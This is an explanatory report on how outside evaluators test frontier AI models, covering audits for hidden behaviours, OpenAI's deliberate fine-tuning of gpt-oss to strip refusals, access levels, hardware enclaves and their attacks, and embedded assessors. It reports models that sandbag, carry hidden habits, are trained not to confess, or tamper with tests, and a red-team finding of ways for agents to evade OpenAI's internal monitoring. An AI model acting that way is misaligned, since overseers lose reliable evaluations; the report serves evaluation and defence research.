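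That is good enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. The evaluator has to change the weights but doesn't need to see them, and a developer could offer this through an interface. The technique may work less well outside the game, because a model that underperforms due to goals it picked up in training may be harder to unlock than one with a password. Ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates.

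Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions for each habit combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

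With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% and needed only queries. It used a second model to write varied text openings, which the target continued without the usual chat format. The next two best tools also used only queries. Tools that read or altered the activations did worse. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the targets often produced false reports of their own faults, which misled the agent.

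The scores partly reflect how well one agent used each tool, which weakens their apparent conflict with Casper and colleagues. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had to write its own text openings, it never tried the tool. The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on targets that had learned their habit from documents describing it. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing.

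Whether a result can be checked without the weights probably also depends on the kind of flaw. Anyone can notice flattery in a model's answers, but a sandbagging model just looks like a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models were harder to catch when the red team had trained them to imitate a real weaker model.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a method based on fine-tuning worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had selected these from 13 models, keeping only those that showed their supposed habit on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. The perfect score therefore applies to habits that are easy to demonstrate once someone knows the trigger.

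### The dangerous models that OpenAI kept

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers deliberately made dangerous versions to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do by fine-tuning the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

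The biology version scored below o3, another OpenAI model, on three of the company's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger threshold. The hacking version barely improved, and no version could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI released the original weights, kept the fine-tuned versions private and published only an outline of the training method.

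Since the original weights were public, outsiders could try to repeat the work after the release, but they did not have OpenAI's training system or internal datasets, and few had the money. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating the work because few organisations beyond the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise.

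One reviewer, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), initially received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts from a similarly fine-tuned version of a different model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI had limited to changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight, plus one adopted in part.

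The review led to improvements even though METR did not have the weights. It asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and retested all the models. This mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

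Another outside group tested a fine-tuned model directly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that it generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison, but was less reliable than o3. Outsiders could therefore check some of OpenAI's claims much better than others:

| OpenAI's claim | What outsiders could check |
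|---|---|
| It tried hard to make the model dangerous | Reviewers read the methods and saw transcripts from a different model |
| The biology version was no stronger than o3 overall | SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version |
| Newer open models had roughly caught up with the biology version | Anyone could test the newer models, but not the fine-tuned one |
| The hacking version barely improved | Readers had the published methods and scores |
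| Every version was below "High" | OpenAI did not share the exact threshold |

When METR pressed OpenAI on the threshold, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, or say how it had registered them. Publishing a hash of the thresholds before the tests would have let OpenAI prove later that it had not changed them.

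OpenAI had to approve METR's review before publication and asked METR to remove a comparison with the confidential draft. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

An outside team could still prove OpenAI wrong by turning the public weights into a more dangerous model than OpenAI did. If the team failed, OpenAI might be right, or the team might have had too little money or skill.

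### Matching access to the question

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, based on what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have. Each level includes everything in the one before. Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to different readings of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. The questions in the last column are based on what they think evaluators could find at each level.

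| Level | Access to the model | Information | Questions an evaluator could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Outline of training data and test results; description of safeguards | Can the model do a dangerous task? Do the safeguards have obvious holes? |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; probabilities of each next word; filter responses | Detailed test methods and settings | What could the model do after fine-tuning? How often does a known failure occur? |
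| AL3 | Activations and gradients; custom training methods; full access to filters | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of training data | Is the model hiding something? Do the developer's records support its claims? |

The first two levels allow evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more.

AL2 makes rare failures much easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain forbidden one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who could only query the model would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With AL2 access, they could read its probability from a single query if they knew which word to look for. AL2 also allows fine-tuning on one correct answer, the most successful technique in the sandbagging game.

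Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't replace another. A hidden trigger would still be very hard to find through queries, even if the evaluator had the entire training dataset. Likewise, an evaluator with access to every gradient could not tell whether the developer had published only its best test runs, because that information is in the developer's records.

They believe developers could offer AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes mainly from open models. None of the levels requires the weights to leave the developer's servers, although hardware enclaves might eventually let someone else host the tests.

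### What the computers cost

Someone who steals a closed model could fine-tune it, just as a gpt-oss user can. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a US government report, quotes the Alignment Research Center's view that auditors need enough resources to simulate what such a person could do. Simulating this for a large model takes a lot of hardware.

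A trillion weights at one byte each fill 1,000 gigabytes, so an evaluator needs 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. A common method of full fine-tuning uses about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For a trillion weights, that comes to about 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 GPUs.

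| Task | Memory needed | 80-gigabyte GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Load a model with 1 trillion weights | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| Train an adapter of 42 million numbers for it | 1,001 GB | 13 |
| Fully fine-tune a model with 120 billion weights | 1,920 GB | 24 |
| Fully fine-tune a model with 1 trillion weights | 16,000 GB | 200 |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need working memory for the text they process. GPUs with more memory would reduce the number of machines needed but not the total memory.

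The smallest machine in Kavianpour and colleagues' survey of data enclaves had eight gigabytes of memory. Loading the trillion-weight model takes 125 times as much memory, and full fine-tuning takes 2,000 times as much. If a GPU cost $2 an hour to rent, the 13 needed for loading would cost about $4,400 a week, and the 200 needed for full fine-tuning would cost about $67,000. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with at least $1 million, which would rent 200 GPUs for about 15 weeks at that price.

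Fine-tuning with an adapter takes hardly more memory than loading the model, which a developer serving it to customers has already done. An enclave on the developer's own machines could therefore offer queries and small fine-tuning jobs at a reasonable cost. An independent body hosting the model itself would first have to obtain the 13 GPUs.

Queries cost money too, especially when the test is a long task in which the model reads files, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices for running three frontier models once through various software-engineering tests. A run of SWE-bench Verified, one of the cheaper tests, cost several hundred dollars. A run of SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of the models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. Running that model thirty times to compare settings or measure random variation would cost more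 than $66,000.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but that some models cost thousands of dollars to test. It warns that independent and academic researchers can't afford many of the newer tests, and that private firms have taken over some of this work without publishing all their data. Automated audits also become expensive when they need many runs. Sheshadri and colleagues' design called for 11,648 investigations, with 56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 repeats.

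### When queries are enough, and when nobody needs the model

Evaluators can check many claims about a model just by querying it. One transcript can show that a safeguard failed, and a few solved tasks can show that a model has a skill. An evaluator who wants to know how a product treats its users can use the product. Deeper access matters most when the developer claims that something is absent, such as a dangerous skill or a hidden behavior.

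The auditor can also be a program. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find flaws planted in models that predict medical outcomes. GPT-6 Astra had one tool, which ran its code and returned the models' predictions, with a limit of 20,000 characters per call. In the main test it had no access to weights, files or the internet.

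An enclave could host an AI auditor in a similar way and delete the session afterwards, so no visitor would leave with knowledge of a jailbreak. But the researchers describe their tool as a guard, not a security boundary, and an enclave with hazardous material would need stronger protection.

Some results can be checked without access to the model. If a model proves a theorem, it can write the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Anyone with the file can run the checker. They must check that the theorem is the one the developer described and that the proof rests on no unusual assumptions, but they don't have to trust the developer or follow the argument. Checking a very long proof may take a powerful computer, but it normally takes far less computing than finding the proof.

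As with Anthropic's hashed exploits, the file doesn't show whether a person helped or how many attempts failed. A proof can also be hazardous, for example if it contains a method for breaking a widely used code. The developer would then have the same problem as with an exploit.

Proofs can support some safety claims about software, for example that a repaired program never reads memory it should not. A computer can check such a claim only after someone has stated it exactly. Nobody has managed this for the claim that a large language model will not deceive its users, so evaluators still have to test the model.

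## Trials of hardware enclaves for testing AI models

An evaluator who tests a closed model on the developer's servers normally has to give the developer the questions. A hardware enclave could avoid this by holding both the questions and the weights on a computer that neither side can look into. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, has tried this twice with outside evaluators, first with harmless stand-ins and then with a commercial Google model. A Brussels think tank has also tested whether evaluators could study a model's internals inside an enclave.

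### How two parties compute on each other's secrets

Cloud companies can encrypt customers' data on disk and while it travels over a network. But a processor normally works on unencrypted data, so whoever runs the machine can read its memory. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains that processor makers developed hardware enclaves to protect data during processing, for customers who were reluctant to trust their cloud provider.

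An AI test is harder to protect because two parties share the machine and each keeps secrets from the other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simpler case, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could start an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each would send their balance only after checking that the enclave was running that program.

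With a model and a set of test questions in place of the bank balances, the procedure is roughly this:

1. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. The processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Engineers call this measurement. In a common scheme, the machine keeps a running value m and replaces it at each step with H(m, hash of the next layer), where H is the hash function. Changing any layer therefore changes the final value.
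3. The processor signs the measurements with a private key that comes from secret numbers the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed report is the attestation. Each party supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so nobody can pass off an old one.
4. Each party compares the measurements with the values it expects. It can work these out by building the software from public source code, or rely on someone else who has.
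5. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions and the test code. Both use encrypted connections tied to the attestation.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties chose beforehand, and shuts down. The temporary key disappears with it.

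The party that rents the machine can switch the enclave off but should have no other special power over it.

Attestation also makes it harder for a developer to falsify a result, since the attestation report shows which software produced it. The report can't show that the model in the enclave is the one the developer sells. Establishing that would require the developer to run its product on attested machines too, with a matching hash of the weights.

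### Redacted code

A developer may not want to show an evaluator the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer show most of the code and redact the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data over a network. An evaluator can hide its grading methods in the same way.

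Readers of the botulinum paper had to take the missing gene sequence on trust, whereas here the evaluator learns that the hidden code has no route for sending the questions out. But the check covers only leaks. Hidden code made entirely of permitted arithmetic could still recognise a test and make the model behave better, as Volkswagen's software did with its cars during emissions tests.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

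OpenMined ran its first trial in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither side owned the machine. Each side also supplied a fabricated version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without the real material, much as OpenSAFELY's users do.

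With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner say more loosely that the same pilot's evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave.

Discussion therefore took up about 96% of the 28 minutes, but running five rows of data through a small model takes very little computing. If the computing had taken a day, the same discussion would have been less than 2% of the total. Trask and colleagues timed only the call, so the figures also leave out the time each organisation needed to collect its approvals, which they had listed as something to assess.

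The outside researcher could see the model's full design, which would be unacceptable for most commercial models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the main milestone because neither side had a real secret to protect.

### Secret questions for Gemini

In the second trial, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, both sides had real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google model. It used reserve questions that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own questions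 about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

AVERI's test used one H100, an NVIDIA GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, on Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe Gemini was.

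The participants believe this double-blind evaluation was the first of a proprietary model of this class. It was an advance on 2025, when Bucknall and colleagues concluded that existing methods did too little to protect evaluators' secrets. But Trask and colleagues report that it fell short of their design in several ways.

Gemini's code relies on Google's own functions as well as public ones. Replacing Google's functions would have taken too much engineering, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system to compare it with Google's build. Its source code is public, but Google's private signing keys go into each build. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

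Google therefore supplied the model, the machine, the operating system and the attestation service used to verify them. In the 2024 pilot, the attestation services came from Microsoft and NVIDIA, neither of which owned the model being tested. The later trial involved real secrets, but its attestation was less independent than the pilot's.

The arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as test questions ending up in a log and later in training data. Preventing such leaks was one of the project's main aims. The arrangement protects less well against a developer determined to see the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The evaluators running these tests may also be the least willing to let the developer vouch for the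 enclave.

Both pilots tested only whether each side could keep its secrets while a model answered questions. AVERI received text, as it would have through an ordinary API. No evaluator fine-tuned the model, looked at its internals, or followed up a surprising answer with a new kind of test. Google also couldn't check the output, because it could not read the answers that left the enclave. This is a modest risk when the output is text from a model that customers can already query, but a greater one when the output includes the model's activations.

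### Studying a model's internals

The previous section's experiments gave evaluators reasons to look beyond a model's answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed an enclave that lets them do so. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe an earlier version in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the current version in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves for the trial.

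The design lets evaluators record a model's activations, change them while the model runs, calculate how changes to the input would affect the output, and see which "experts" the model uses (many large models contain specialised parts and send each token to only a few of them). A separate system restricts and monitors everything that leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes what appears to be the same architecture, with a standard interface that returns such measurements without revealing the weights.

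Data leaving the enclave needs controls because a visitor could use recorded activations to reconstruct weights. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix in the earlier example, the recording would be 134 megabytes at two bytes per number. With a limit of one megabyte a day, removing the data for one matrix would take more than four months, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. A 16-kilobyte steering vector would fit well within the limit, but it is of little use without the model. A size limit therefore works much better against weight theft than against jailbreaks.

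Pour Demain tried the approach on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. Ordinary queries took 6.7% longer with the enclave's protection switched on, and 33.4% longer with a tool for reading activations attached.

Most of the slowdown comes from the connection between the main processor and the GPUs. The GPUs run at almost full speed, but the enclave has to encrypt everything that passes between them and the processor. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. But the tool has to copy out activations between steps, so it turns the recording off, and the processor has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted connection.

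McCann-Sayles and Verma also give times in seconds, apparently for a different model:

| | Protection off | Protection on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33.1% |
| Reading activations | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38.3% |

Reading activations inside the enclave took 4.9 times as long as ordinary queries outside it. But the tool alone, without the enclave, slowed the work by a factor of 3.5. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording on for every layer except the ones under study, which should recover some of the lost speed.

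The tool is an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. *vLLM-Lens*, its developers' introduction, explains that it works only with the residual stream, the running set of activations that a model passes from layer to layer, so it can't provide everything in Pour Demain's design. The developers used it outside an enclave to run an evaluation of a trillion-weight model across four machines in under five minutes. Pour Demain's trial used at most eight GPUs, and the model was public, so this was another practice run. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says the underlying hardware is ready for production, but the interface for studying internals still needs to be built and tested.

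### What the protection costs

The 2026 report gives the enclave's overhead as under 5%, a figure NVIDIA published in 2023 rather than one measured in the Gemini trial. Independent results vary widely.

In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran a model with eight billion weights on one H200. The overhead on throughput was 63% when the model handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 together. Handling many requests together keeps the GPU busy for longer between messages, so the encrypted connection matters less. For the same reason, the overhead on the wait for the first token fell from 38% to 11% as the prompt grew from 32 tokens to 1,024.

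An evaluator who reads each answer before thinking of the next question will pay more per answer than one who can send thousands of prepared questions in large batches. Most organisations that could run such a test can afford the extra cost. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, running the GPUs a third longer would add roughly $1,450 to a weekly bill of $4,400.

### Attacks on enclaves

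Hardware enclaves have had serious weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents a prototype for running safety benchmarks in cloud enclaves, mentions three kinds:

- Side channels reveal secrets indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes.
- In active attacks, whoever controls the machine interferes with the enclave while it is running.
- Memory aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same piece of physical memory, which can give the machine's operator a way to reach protected data.

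The 2024 pilot's report also describes fault injection, in which attackers disturb a chip to cause an error they can exploit. The pilot's organisers argue that discovering such attacks helped enclaves on ordinary processors mature; enclaves on GPUs are newer.

Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine. In their 2026 report, Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider who inspected the memory chips would find only encrypted data. Encryption protects against someone who only reads the memory, but aliasing and fault injection may bypass it without breaking it. The most damaging outcome would be the theft of a chip's secret numbers, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge would break the whole chain of trust. A thief could use these numbers to sign a false attestation for an ordinary computer and read everything the other party sent to it.

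Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new firmware. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so an evaluator can refuse to use a machine that has not been updated. An update can protect later tests, but not secrets that have already leaked.

The choice of host matters because the host has physical control of the machine. A physical attack could expose the evaluator's questions if the developer hosts the enclave, or the model's weights if the evaluator does. The developer is usually the better host, because an evaluator can write new questions but nobody can recall leaked weights. A neutral cloud company might be a better host when the questions are hazardous or classified. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* offers three hosting arrangements that divide trust in different ways.

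Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of the software that manages a group of cloud machines may be able to open a session inside a protected machine. Their system therefore releases decryption keys only to a program that has passed its own attestation. The system is not meant to resist side-channel attacks, although it includes some defences against them.

Large models may create new side channels. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal proprietary details about a model. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a request for information from industry and researchers, lists better resistance to side channels among the advances enclaves need before they are suitable for AI.

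The model could also attack the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tampered with the test software or its own weights, the measurements would no longer match and the enclave would stop. This would require the system to keep taking measurements throughout the test. The procedure above measures each layer only when it loads, so it could miss later changes.

### Proving a score without trusting a chip

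A zero-knowledge proof could let people verify a test result mathematically instead of trusting a chip maker. The developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, similar to the hashes Anthropic published for its exploits. It would then run the model on an agreed set of questions and produce a proof, for example, that the committed model gave certain answers. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer could not secretly switch models between the commitment and the test.

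A developer's proof would hide the weights from the evaluator but not the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to produce the proof. The score also has to follow from a rule that a computer can apply, whereas AVERI's staff graded Gemini's answers themselves. A commitment, like an attestation, cannot show that customers are using the model that was tested.

The larger obstacle is the computation a proof requires. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token performs about two trillion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Answering 1,000 questions at 500 tokens each takes about 10¹⁸ operations, and the proof has to account for all of them. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running the model, the proof for a one-hour test would take about six weeks. The real multiple depends on the method, but Tlaie and Farrell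 thought it had not been shown that such proofs could scale to large models. Schambach and colleagues' attestation took about 1.2 seconds, and that time doesn't grow with the number of questions.

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a joint result without revealing their secrets to each other. They exchange encrypted or scrambled data and need no special chip. *Auditor in a box* notes that the method can require prohibitive amounts of computing and communication, and that the parties must formally specify the whole calculation in advance. For large models, hardware enclaves are currently more practical, even though they require trust in the manufacturer.

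### Is agreement now the bottleneck?

Trask and colleagues conclude from both pilots that the main obstacles to double-blind evaluation are now legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead. They would like attestation to become as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

There is good evidence that the basic technology works. Apple uses enclaves with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs for its private AI service, according to Google Cloud, which hosts them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

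The claim about computing overhead is convincing for tests that consist of queries, because an extra 5%, or even 60%, would rarely decide whether such a test went ahead. But technology can also delay an evaluation in other ways. In the Gemini trial, the engineers could not remove Google's proprietary functions and had to rely on Google's services to verify the enclave. These technical problems slow agreement because lawyers and security staff have to decide whether to accept the remaining risks.

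Scale is another limitation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but the largest models need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues describe such clusters as their next milestone. The supporting software also has gaps. When Schambach and colleagues tested attestation on an H200, the open-source verifier did not recognise all of the GPU's measurements, so they had to skip the unknown ones. They also skipped one check of the processor's signature because their system was a pre-production model.

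Fine-tuning would add both kinds of work. Schambach and colleagues designed their system for training as well as queries, but they timed only queries. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model in an enclave also creates new weights, and the parties have to decide whether to delete them. If they delete them, a second evaluator has to repeat the training. Attestation would help the second evaluator, since matching hashes could confirm that the developer had supplied the same starting model.

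Standard procedures could shorten the approvals. If both sides approve one program for asking questions and grading answers, they can reuse it with new questions. This works less well for an open-ended investigation, in which each discovery leads to a different test. If the code for each new test required 27 minutes of discussion, as in the 2024 pilot, 100 tests would take about 45 hours of joint calls.

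*Auditor in a box* proposes putting a trusted language model in the enclave as a go-between for the developer and the evaluator. The model could examine both sides' secrets, follow up on whatever it found and report only a conclusion. Both sides would approve it once, at the start. Attestation could prove which model was investigating, but they would still need another reason to trust its judgement.

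## What outside reviewers of frontier AI receive in practice

Most outside reviews of AI models do not use a hardware enclave. The simplest alternative is to send researchers a copy of the model and trust them to keep it private. Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models, giving the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

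The largest version had 65 billion weights, which fill 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and take about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, blame the leak on a mixture of human error, technical error and weak protection. Meta had relied almost entirely on "safe people", one of the Five Safes, and a single leak made the weights permanently public. The IBBIS scheme for protein-design data has the same weakness.

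### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities even if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The rival sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Suppose a rival is training a copy of a model and asks the original to complete "The capital of Australia is". The original gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. If the rival can see these probabilities as well as the answer "Canberra", the rival gets more training information from each query, including how close the wrong answers came. Training adjusts the copy's probabilities, q, to reduce −Σ p log q, where p stands for the original's probabilities and the sum covers every possible next word.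 If the copy starts at 60%, 30% and 10%, the sum is about 0.60. It reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the copy's probabilities match the original's.

These next-word probabilities also help evaluators measure rare failures. But a distilled copy can't replace the original in a safety review. It imitates the original's answers using different weights, so an evaluator could not use it to check a claim about the original's internals.

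In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned misuse of OpenAI's API, not illegal access. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

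An evaluator adds little to this risk by sending queries that any customer could buy. The risk is greater if the evaluator receives probabilities, unedited reasoning or an unreleased model. An enclave that limits how much data can leave would help. At a limit of one megabyte a day, exporting a million answers of 2,000 characters each, or two gigabytes, would take about five and a half years. An ordinary API has to send the answers out, so the developer can only limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious patterns, which a thorough evaluator may also produce.

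### How experts rate each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025, with support from Google. The participants included evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. The resulting paper covers closed models only, and sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories:

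- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
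- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

A matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the experts saw no connection:

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
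|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. It doesn't mean the attack is likely or would do great harm. Queries rate high for jailbreaks because an attacker needs to query a model to jailbreak it. If customers can already buy access to the model, refusing queries to an evaluator wouldn't help prevent jailbreaks.

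The last row fits the earlier comparison of file sizes, because test questions and lists of known weaknesses are short and evaluators constantly have to handle them.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Each box contains a single rating, which doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. The paper concludes that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but the full matrix doesn't clearly support this. Access to a model's configuration, such as the standing instructions a developer gives it, has no "high" ratings, while queries and evaluation data have one each.

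Most of the paper's examples, such as the theft of login tokens from a sales chatbot, also come from outside safety testing. These examples show that such attacks happen, but not how often evaluators cause or suffer them. A more direct example comes from METR, the evaluation nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

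The paper argues for more outside evaluation under shared security rules, although Google's support could raise suspicions that the exercise would exaggerate the dangers of access. Its suggested controls include hardware enclaves, session logs and logins that expire automatically. Contracts would also require evaluators to destroy data and forbid them from logging answers in a way that would allow distillation. These terms could make results harder to check, because an evaluator that has destroyed its transcripts has much less evidence to show anyone who doubts its findings.

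### Bringing reviewers to the evidence

Developers have increasingly shown private material to a few reviewers instead of sending it to many. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR received unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. For a similar review in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

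In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The update compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who supervise large banks from inside. The comparison is somewhat generous, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

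OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the terms. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Close access has exposed faults that a document review would probably have missed. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

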